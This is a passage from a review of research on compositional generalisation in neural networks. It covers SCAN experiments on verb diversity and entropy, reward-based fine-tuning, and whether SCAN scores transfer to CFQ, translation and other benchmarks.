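Gordon and colleagues went furthest in this direction in 2019, with a network built to treat all verbs alike. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (Wold, Charpentier and Simon, 2025) uses this network as a reference and points out that someone has to list the interchangeable words by hand. The list identifies "jump" as a verb before training starts.

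### Adding verbs to the training data

Standard networks can also get the missing information from better data. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* reports that transformers reach near-perfect accuracy on "jump" when the training set contains many more verbs, all used in combinations. "Jump" still appears only on its own, unlike in Andreas's augmented data.

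*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* followed up this observation with a large experiment. Type diversity is the number of different words or constructions of one grammatical type in the training data. The researchers suspected that it would help with new constructions just as it does with new words, so they built versions of SCAN in which they could vary the diversity of three types.

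| Type | Held-out member | Its use in training | Other members added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | "jump" | only on its own | 0, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Ways to combine a verb and a direction | "opposite" | only in "walk opposite right" | 0, 1, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Ways to order three verb phrases | second, third, first | one simple command | 0, 4, 8 or 16 |

The added verbs are nonsense words that behave like "walk". The second type of added construction puts a nonsense word between the verb and the direction. For example, "walk avaa left" becomes LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. The third type replaces "twice" and "thrice" with a single word at the start of the command, which sets the output order of the three phrases that follow. The held-out word turns "walk", "look" and "run" into LOOK, RUN and WALK. The network receives each of these words as one token, so it can't use the spelling to work out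 what the word does.

Combining the three columns of numbers in every possible way gives 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 training sets. The researchers trained a small transformer (about a million adjustable numbers) 14 times on each set, for a total of 1,680 runs, and always used the same test. They kept all but one of the training sets at nearly the same size, between 440,520 and 467,840 tokens, so more verbs meant fewer examples of each verb, and the quantity of data can't explain an improvement. The exception was the set without any additions, which had 388,263 tokens and somewhat shorter outputs, and they drew no conclusions from it alone.

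For all three types, accuracy was between 0% and 3% with little diversity of that type and between 60% and 90% with a lot of it. New constructions were no harder than new words when the numbers of constructions and words were comparable. Earlier researchers had concluded from COGS that structure is harder than vocabulary for transformers, but COGS has hundreds of nouns and only a few ways to build a noun phrase.

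One type of diversity sometimes changed the effect of another. With ten added verbs, accuracy on "jump" rose from 3% to 14% as the number of added verb-and-direction constructions went from 0 to 90. With 90 added verbs, the same change lowered it from 93% to 76%. The researchers reason that any variety helps a network trained on few verbs, but when there are already plenty of verbs, the new constructions only replace other examples.

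For "opposite", the gain levelled off at about 60 added constructions. "Opposite" yields three actions, and 30 additions already include all five other possible constructions that yield three. Further additions yield longer outputs and are less like the test case. So the gain seems to depend on how closely the added constructions resemble the held-out one, not just on how many there are.

The experiment covers only transformers with one group of settings, and its results vary a good deal between runs. The researchers say these results don't show that transformers would reach human-level or perfect generalisation with enough diversity. Accuracy usually levels off before 100%.

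### Why accuracy rose with compound divergence

In the versions of SCAN with added verbs, accuracy on "jump" rose with compound divergence, contrary to what Keysers and colleagues had found. Accuracy also rose with compound divergence when new constructions were added, with a correlation of 0.96 for ways to combine a verb and a direction and 0.89 for ways to order three phrases.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that training and test both use the same three verbs equally often, and consider only the elements and combinations that contain a verb. The divergence is zero. Now someone adds 90 verbs to the training set and uses all 93 equally. The three old verbs keep 3/93 of the training data, and the two measures become

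compound divergence = 1 − (3/93)^0.1 ≈ 0.29

atom divergence = 1 − (3/93)^0.5 ≈ 0.82

The network does better because its training data are spread over more material. The test items are no less familiar in kind than before.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* concludes that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure of a split's difficulty. In the experiments of Keysers and colleagues, a higher value meant that the test required more new combinations, but in the paper's own experiments it meant that the training set gave broader support for the same test.

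The objection is sound against the broad claim that compound divergence captures the core difficulty of compositional generalisation. It is weaker against the splits that Keysers and colleagues built, which keep single elements about equally common in training and test. Adding dozens of verbs to only one of the two sets breaks that condition. When the condition is met, the negative relationship they found between compound divergence and accuracy may well hold.

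### How evenly the verbs are used

Wold and colleagues varied the training data in a different way and measured the variation with a single number, entropy. They used a version of SCAN with eight verbs and no "turn", in which every command joins two phrases with "and" or "after". One verb can appear in training only in the phrase that comes second in the output, but in the test it is always in the phrase that comes first.

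The difficulty should then depend on which verbs the network sees in the restricted slot. If pᵥ is the share of verb *v* there, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

The entropy of the verb slot is 0 bits if the slot always holds the restricted verb, 1 if two verbs share it equally and 3 if all eight do. Wold and colleagues raised the entropy in two ways. In one, they started with the restricted verb alone and gradually mixed in the other seven together. In the other, they added one verb at a time.

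Accuracy rose with entropy for recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers in both versions, and all of them did badly at 1 bit. In the mixing version, the transformer was close to 100% at 2 bits. It got similar results with training sets of 3,000 to 6,000 different commands, so here too the composition of the data mattered more than the amount. Gordon and colleagues' network, which is built to treat verbs as equal, solved the task at every entropy level.

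The mixing version adds to the work on type diversity by showing that using existing words more evenly can help as much as adding new ones, since its language has the same eight verbs throughout. But entropy doesn't fully explain the results. At 2 bits, the transformer got nearly everything right in the mixing version, but only about 80% when four verbs shared the slot equally.

This test is easier than "jump", which limits what a high score can prove. The restricted verb appears in training with all its modifiers, but never in the position where it is tested. Each verb forms 21 phrases in this grammar, so a table of 8 × 21 = 168 phrases would solve the test completely, at any entropy. The networks that failed at low entropy had therefore not even learned to translate a phrase the same way in every position. Those that succeeded at high entropy may have learned only that, and nothing about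 single words.

### Rewarding the whole answer

Ordinary training corrects a network action by action. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tried judging only the complete output, because a sequence can look right at every step and still break the rule for the whole. They used two pretrained language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, and first gave both ordinary supervised training on SCAN.

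In the second stage, the model writes eight answers to each training command. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The method then compares each reward *r* with the average of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (*r* − average) / standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers then get an advantage of about 1.7, which makes them more likely, and the wrong ones get −0.6, which makes them less likely. In a second variant, an answer also gets partial credit for containing the right actions and for following the right pattern of repetition. The table shows exact-match accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

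| Model and training | Length | "Turn left" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised only | 11.9 | 69.0 |
| Llama, reward for correct answers | 18.5 | 71.5 |
| Llama, partial credit | 23.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen, supervised only | 18.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen, reward for correct answers | 22.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen, partial credit | 21.8 | 78.8 |

Rewards improved scores in every case, but the gain on "turn left" was less than three points. The recurrent network that was not given its own output had scored 90.8% on that test in 2018, without any pretraining. The gains on the length test were larger, but the scores remained near the 19.8% limit.

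A further experiment explains the pattern. After supervised training alone, the model's first answer to a length command was right 11.0% of the time, and at least one of ten answers was right 23.8% of the time. After training with the simple reward, the first figure rose to 18.6% and the second stayed at 23.8%. The rewards made the model more likely to choose a correct answer that it could already produce, but hardly extended what it could produce. This follows from the method, because when all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group about what a right answer looks like.

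Fu and Liu did not test "jump", because they considered the other two splits more challenging. That may be true for pretrained models, whose training text includes "jump" as an ordinary English verb. T5's success on "jump" is consistent with this, although BART, also pretrained, failed. Rewards of this kind would probably do little for a network trained from scratch, because they apply only to training commands, none of which combines "jump" with other words.

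### A poor vocabulary or an easier test

The experiments with added verbs can be interpreted in two ways. The first is that the networks of 2018 failed because of a flaw in SCAN, since three verbs are too few to show that verbs form a class. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* takes this view and calls the original results misleading. The second is that extra verbs make the test easy again, because a network that has seen dozens of verbs in every pattern can pass by putting one more word into a familiar slot.

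The second reading is wrong in its simplest form, in which the shortcut is a table of whole phrases. No number of extra verbs would make such a table work on "jump", because training contains only one of the 21 phrases with that word. The table's score would rise from 4.2% with four verbs to 4.7% with 94, and it could never exceed 1/21, about 4.8%. A transformer that scores 93% must therefore have learned something about single words.

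The network has probably learned a pattern with a gap, such as "*x* twice", and a tendency to fill the gap with new words. This is hard to distinguish from a rule, because the pattern gives the right answer for a word that the network has never seen in that position, which is all that Lake and Baroni asked for with "dax". Extra verbs also make the pattern more useful to learn. Under SCAN's rules, 94 verbs would give 1,992 phrases instead of 102, so a training set of the usual size would contain each phrase far less often, and learning phrases one at a time would work poorly.

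The second reading has better support. If variety had taught the transformer to recombine parts in general, the 90 new verbs should also have helped it with "opposite", which it had also learned from a single example. They made no difference there, and only other constructions of the same type helped. The network learned that verbs are interchangeable, but it needed dozens of further examples to learn the same about constructions.

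The first reading is right that the 2018 scores were a poor guide to what standard networks can do. But the scores did reflect a real difference in how many words people and networks need in order to generalise. The volunteers in the 2019 experiment with nonsense words managed with four colour words. The transformers needed between ten and ninety extra verbs before they treated "jump" like the others, and with ten they were still wrong most of the time.

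## Whether a SCAN score predicts performance elsewhere

If SCAN measures a general ability to recombine familiar parts, a change that raises a network's score on the "jump" split should also help with other tasks that need it. Researchers have tested this on database queries, on translation and across several benchmarks. Pre-training on ordinary text helped in more than one of these tests, and changes made for SCAN helped translation when training data were scarce. Otherwise, a score on one SCAN split was a poor predictor of scores even on the other SCAN splits.

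### From SCAN to database queries

*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* provides the most direct check. It took the network from *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, which had nearly solved "jump", and trained it on CFQ, the dataset of English questions and database queries. CFQ has three MCD splits, built the same way as SCAN's. The table shows percentage accuracy, and the MCD columns give the average over the three splits.

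| Network | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive-substitution network | 98.8 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.0 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 17.8 |
| T5-small, not pre-trained | 1.4 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| T5-small, pre-trained | 84.1 | 6.9 | 28.0 |

The network with the best score on "jump" has the worst score on CFQ. This is partly because its design assumes that every output token comes from some input word, while a database query contains tokens such as SELECT that don't correspond to any word in the question. The researchers added extra tokens to the start of each question to work around this, and searched for better settings. But the network also got only 2.0% on SCAN's own MCD splits, which don't have this problem.

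The network did worse than general-purpose designs on the MCD splits, and the gap was even clearer at moderate compound divergence. Swapping one word for another solves few of the MCD examples, which would explain a small gain but not a worse result. The researchers concluded that the network's special mechanism can hurt performance when the combinations change.

Their broader conclusion, that gains from specialised designs don't transfer, rests on few cases. They tested only one other specialised network, the Neural Shuffle-Exchange Network, which was designed for learning algorithms. It scored 0.0% on "jump", so it had no gain there to transfer. It reached 98.3% on a random split of SCAN but at most 56.6% on a random split of CFQ, which suggests that SCAN's random split is easy for reasons that don't hold for realistic questions.

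Like the severed networks of 2018, this network generates its output without access to its earlier tokens. The researchers ran an ablation to test whether target-side dependencies in the queries caused its failure, and found that access to earlier outputs explained only a small part of the LSTM's advantage.

Two systems that scored 100% on SCAN's length split were not tested on CFQ because they would have needed substantial changes first. Andreas's data augmentation method helped a great deal on SCAN's "jump" split, but Ruis and colleagues reported largely negative results when they applied it to gSCAN.

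### What pre-training changes

T5 learned from a large amount of English text (pre-training) before the researchers trained it further on SCAN or CFQ. Comparing the smallest T5 with an identical network that skipped pre-training isolates the effect of pre-training. It raised accuracy by 83 percentage points on SCAN's "jump" split and by 7 points on CFQ, but lowered accuracy on SCAN's length split from 19.4% to 10.9%.

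*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* offers a likely explanation. Pre-training gives similar words similar internal representations, so "jump" already resembles "walk" before training on SCAN begins. This similarity is almost all the network needs for the "jump" test, but it doesn't help much with building longer outputs. On CFQ, too, the gains from pre-training were limited to lengths that occurred in training.

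Larger versions of T5 pull the tests further apart.

| T5 version | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, length | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (60 million parameters) | 84.1 | 10.9 | 28.0 |
| Base | 99.5 | 14.4 | 31.2 |
| Large | 98.3 | 5.2 | 34.8 |
| 3B | 99.0 | 3.3 | 40.2 |
| 11B (11 billion parameters) | 98.3 | 2.0 | 40.9 |

Every increase in size improved the CFQ score, while the length score mostly fell. From the second row on, the "jump" scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the larger models. The researchers ran the three largest models only once on "jump" and length, so small differences in those scores mean little, but the fall in the length score from 14.4% to 2.0% is hard to attribute to chance.

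Results on the two benchmarks have since diverged further. In 2026, Fu and Liu trained Llama and Qwen language models that averaged 81.1% and 78.7% on CFQ's MCD splits after supervised training alone, about twice the score of the largest T5. On SCAN's length split, the same two models did no better than the recurrent networks of 2018. Qwen outscored Llama on both SCAN splits that Fu and Liu tried, but not on CFQ.

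### From SCAN to translation

*Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* tests whether a SCAN score predicts performance in machine translation. The researchers modified a transformer in several ways that greatly improved its SCAN scores. They then chose one of the modified versions that did about as well as an ordinary transformer on a standard translation task and compared the two under different conditions.

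The improvements on SCAN brought no direct benefit when training data was plentiful. With little data, the modifications improved BLEU by up to 13.1% relative to the ordinary transformer, which would raise a score of 20.0 to about 22.6. On an English–French task that the researchers built so that the test sentences differ systematically from the training sentences, an accuracy measure improved by 14%.

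The amount of data probably matters because it determines how often a network faces a problem like "jump". In millions of sentence pairs, common words usually appear in many constructions. In a small collection, many words appear only once or twice, and the network has to use them in sentences unlike any it has seen. The invented adjective "daxy" in the original SCAN paper was an extreme case.

The result is the best evidence that some of what SCAN measures is useful elsewhere. But the researchers picked a version that performed competitively on standard translation, so the gains don't show that every change that improves SCAN scores would also improve translation. In the 2018 translation experiment, for example, networks that did not receive their own output as input had slightly lower BLEU scores, even where the same restriction had raised their SCAN scores.

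### Agreement between eighteen splits

Sun and colleagues compared benchmarks by training six kinds of model on eighteen splits of four datasets: SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery (questions about geography) and Spider (questions about many databases). Two of the models, T5 and BART, were pre-trained. The other four were trained from scratch: two LSTMs, a transformer and Neural-BTG, a parser-based model designed for compositional generalisation.

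Their measure is concurrence, the correlation between the models' scores on two splits. They mainly used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether both splits put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The five T5 models in the table above, for example, form ten pairs. CFQ and SCAN's length split rank only one pair, small and base, in the same order and the other nine in opposite orders, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated rankings would average 0.

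The average concurrence between two different splits was 0.22. Six models form fifteen pairs, so this corresponds to two splits agreeing on about nine pairs of models, where chance would give seven or eight. Agreement can't be perfect, because the same model scores differently when training starts from different random numbers. Sun and colleagues compared each split with itself across such runs and got an average of 0.76. Of the 153 pairs of different splits, 10 scored above 0.7, which they counted as high.

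SCAN did especially badly, and only one of the 28 pairs of SCAN splits passed, length with MCD3. Of the 80 pairs that combine a SCAN split with a split of another dataset, two passed, and both include SCAN's template split, which holds out a whole pattern instead of one word. The six models' average scores fall in the same order on the template split and Spider's random split. But five of the six models scored between 0.0% and 1.1% on the template split, so this agreement depends on differences of a few tenths of a point.

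The two pre-trained models show what low concurrence means in practice. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | T5 | BART |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 95.0 | 0.4 |
| SCAN, template | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 70.3 | 63.1 |
| COGS, new kinds of sentence | 82.9 | 78.6 |
| GeoQuery, template | 91.0 | 77.1 |
| Spider, template | 39.6 | 21.6 |

A model's score on one SCAN split can be a poor guide to its performance on other tests. T5 scored 95.0% on "jump" but got only about a third of commands with a new pattern right. BART scored 0.4% on "jump", yet came within five points of T5 on COGS. Neural-BTG scored 12.3% on SCAN's random split, which nearly every other network solves, but 79.0% on GeoQuery's random split.

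### Why the splits disagree

One possible reason is that the splits test different abilities. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) classifies them using cognitive scientist Robert Hadley's levels of systematicity. A learner is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences in which every word is in a position it also had in training, and strongly systematic if it can use words in positions where it never saw them. The survey suggests that SCAN's random split tests only the weak kind, while the held-out-word split is meant to test the strong kind, but without recursion. On this view, a network can pass one split and fail the other.

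This explains the contrast between "jump" and the random split well, but not the disagreement between datasets. If agreement depended mainly on the kind of ability tested, splits that test the same kind should agree across datasets. But Sun and colleagues found an average concurrence of 0.32 between different datasets split by the same method, slightly less than the 0.38 between different splits of one dataset. Splitting by length was the only method they could apply to all four datasets, and under it SCAN's ranking had a concurrence of 0.01 with COGS, 0.01 with Spider and −0.09 with GeoQuery.

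SCAN's vocabulary also affects how models score. Sun and colleagues replaced words in SCAN's "turn left" split with nonsense strings, some made of random letters and others of alternating consonants and vowels. The task's structure stayed the same, and models trained from scratch did about as well as before, but pre-trained models did far worse. The rankings before and after the change had a concurrence of only 0.23 to 0.29, so renaming the words produced what is practically a different benchmark.

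Some of that drop may occur because a pre-trained model splits an unfamiliar string into several pieces that it has never had to treat as one word. But the experiment still shows that part of a pre-trained model's score on SCAN comes from knowing English.

### Large language models and public test data

Large language models can attempt SCAN without training on it, from instructions and a few examples in the prompt. *Route-and-Reason* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper about dividing a problem between cheap and expensive models, used 200 SCAN tasks as one of its four benchmarks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 68% right when it worked through the steps in order and 52% when it produced two candidate answers for each step and kept the better one. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 17% and 13% with the same two methods.

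GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so these scores don't show what current models can do. They are also hard to compare with the 2018 results, because GPT-4o saw only a few examples in a prompt, while the 2018 networks trained on 16,728 commands. With 200 tasks, chance can move a score of 68% by six or seven points in either direction. GPT-4o scored higher on SCAN with ordered steps than with two candidates, but on a set of mathematics problems it scored 51.5% with ordered steps and 63% with two candidates.

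A low score from a prompted model may also reflect how it answers more than what it has learned. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested whether models can judge, for example, that a runner who set a new record set a record, while an alleged thief may not be a thief. One Llama 2 model scored 78.0 on this test before it was trained to follow instructions and 18.0 afterwards. Simple classifiers could still predict the right answers from the models' internal states better than chance, including for the instruction-trained versions.

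A high score may instead overstate how well a pre-trained model generalises, because the model may have already seen the test material. SCAN's commands and answers have been public for about eight years, and many papers print its rules. Dhar and colleagues call SCAN and similar tests a poor fit for pre-trained models, since the splits are designed for networks trained from scratch and their English is probably already in the pre-training text. Even if researchers leave "jump twice" out of SCAN's training set, a model may have been trained earlier on web pages that contain it. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*.

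How much this matters depends on the model's training data. Ordinary English contains "jump twice" but not the answer JUMP JUMP, so a model trained on it learns that "jump" is a verb without learning the task. A copy of the dataset would also contain the answers. Both papers argue from the way these models learn, not from a measurement of how much of SCAN was in their training data.

Leakage of test answers into training data should raise scores, so it can explain a high score more easily than a low one. The Llama and Qwen models of 2026 got most of the length split wrong, although every answer had been public for years. If the answers were in their training data, the models had not retained them in a usable form. The "jump" split mostly requires knowing the word's class, which a model can learn in pre-training, so even a perfect score from a pre-trained model would be weak evidence that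 it can learn to use a new word.

Giving a small network SCAN's rules does not guarantee success either. Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, placed a list of the rules before every command and trained an ordinary transformer on the result. It scored 0.03% on "jump", compared with 0.40% without the list. Their own system, whose transformer was trained on randomly generated grammars and never on SCAN, scored above 99% on every split they tried. It needs a correct list of rules, which a separate component extracts from examples. When the researchers introduced small errors into the list, accuracy on the whole dataset fell from 99.6% to below 0.2%.

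### A test with nothing held out

Xu and colleagues try to avoid leakage by not splitting the data into training and test sets. They show a model all the examples and ask it for a program that generates them. Each input is a string of four letters, and each output is a grid of sixteen cells. Each letter has two possible values and controls its own four cells, so there are 2⁴ = 16 examples.

The score depends on how compactly the program describes the data. A program that has found the rule needs a table with one line for each value of each letter, which comes to 2 × (4 + 16) = 40 entries. A program that merely lists the examples needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Every example that the program gets wrong adds another 20. With L for the total, kept between 40 and 320, the score is

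100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40)

When each letter controlled one row of the grid, the programs written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, averaged 46.7 entries and 0.27 errors. That gives L ≈ 52 and a score of 95.7. The score was 27.3 when each letter controlled a column, and 0.7 when each controlled four cells picked at random. The rule has the same structure in all three cases, and a program that implemented it would be equally short in each.

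The problem Sun and colleagues found between benchmarks also appears within a single task that has no held-out data. A row is a continuous stretch of text and a column is not, and that difference alone was enough to keep the model from finding the rule. Leakage therefore can't fully explain why scores for composition vary so much between tests.

### An artificial test as a ranking and as an experiment

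The figures from Sun and colleagues are good evidence for critics of artificial data. Splits of the two datasets written by people, GeoQuery and Spider, had an average concurrence of 0.54 with each other. The average was 0.22 between two artificial splits and 0.19 between an artificial split and a human-written one. A test made of real questions is therefore a better guide for choosing a model to answer real questions.

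GeoQuery and Spider both require models to produce database queries, so their agreement may come from the shared task as much as from being written by people. Even 0.54 is well below the threshold for high concurrence, so natural data don't show which model composes best either.

Defenders of SCAN can reply that Lake and Baroni invented a small language to control exactly what a network had seen, not to pick a translation system. That control is useful whether or not SCAN scores agree with scores on other tests. Wold and colleagues relied on it when they varied how evenly the verbs filled one slot, which nobody could do with sentences collected from the web.

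Some explanations found in this way have carried over to other datasets better than the model rankings have. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* found that more variety within a grammatical type helped models handle new members of that type on both SCAN and a variant of COGS, even though a model's score on one dataset is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

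That defence covers experiments that change one thing and measure the effect, but it is much weaker for papers that propose a new method and offer SCAN scores as evidence that it generalises. Such papers still appear. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), for instance, extracts templates with open slots from the training data to raise accuracy on two SCAN splits, "jump" and "around right". Such templates suit those splits very well, but success there may not carry over to other benchmarks. The primitive-substitution network nearly solved "jump" but scored only 7.1% on CFQ's MCD splits. Noviello and colleagues list testing only on SCAN among the limitations of their work.
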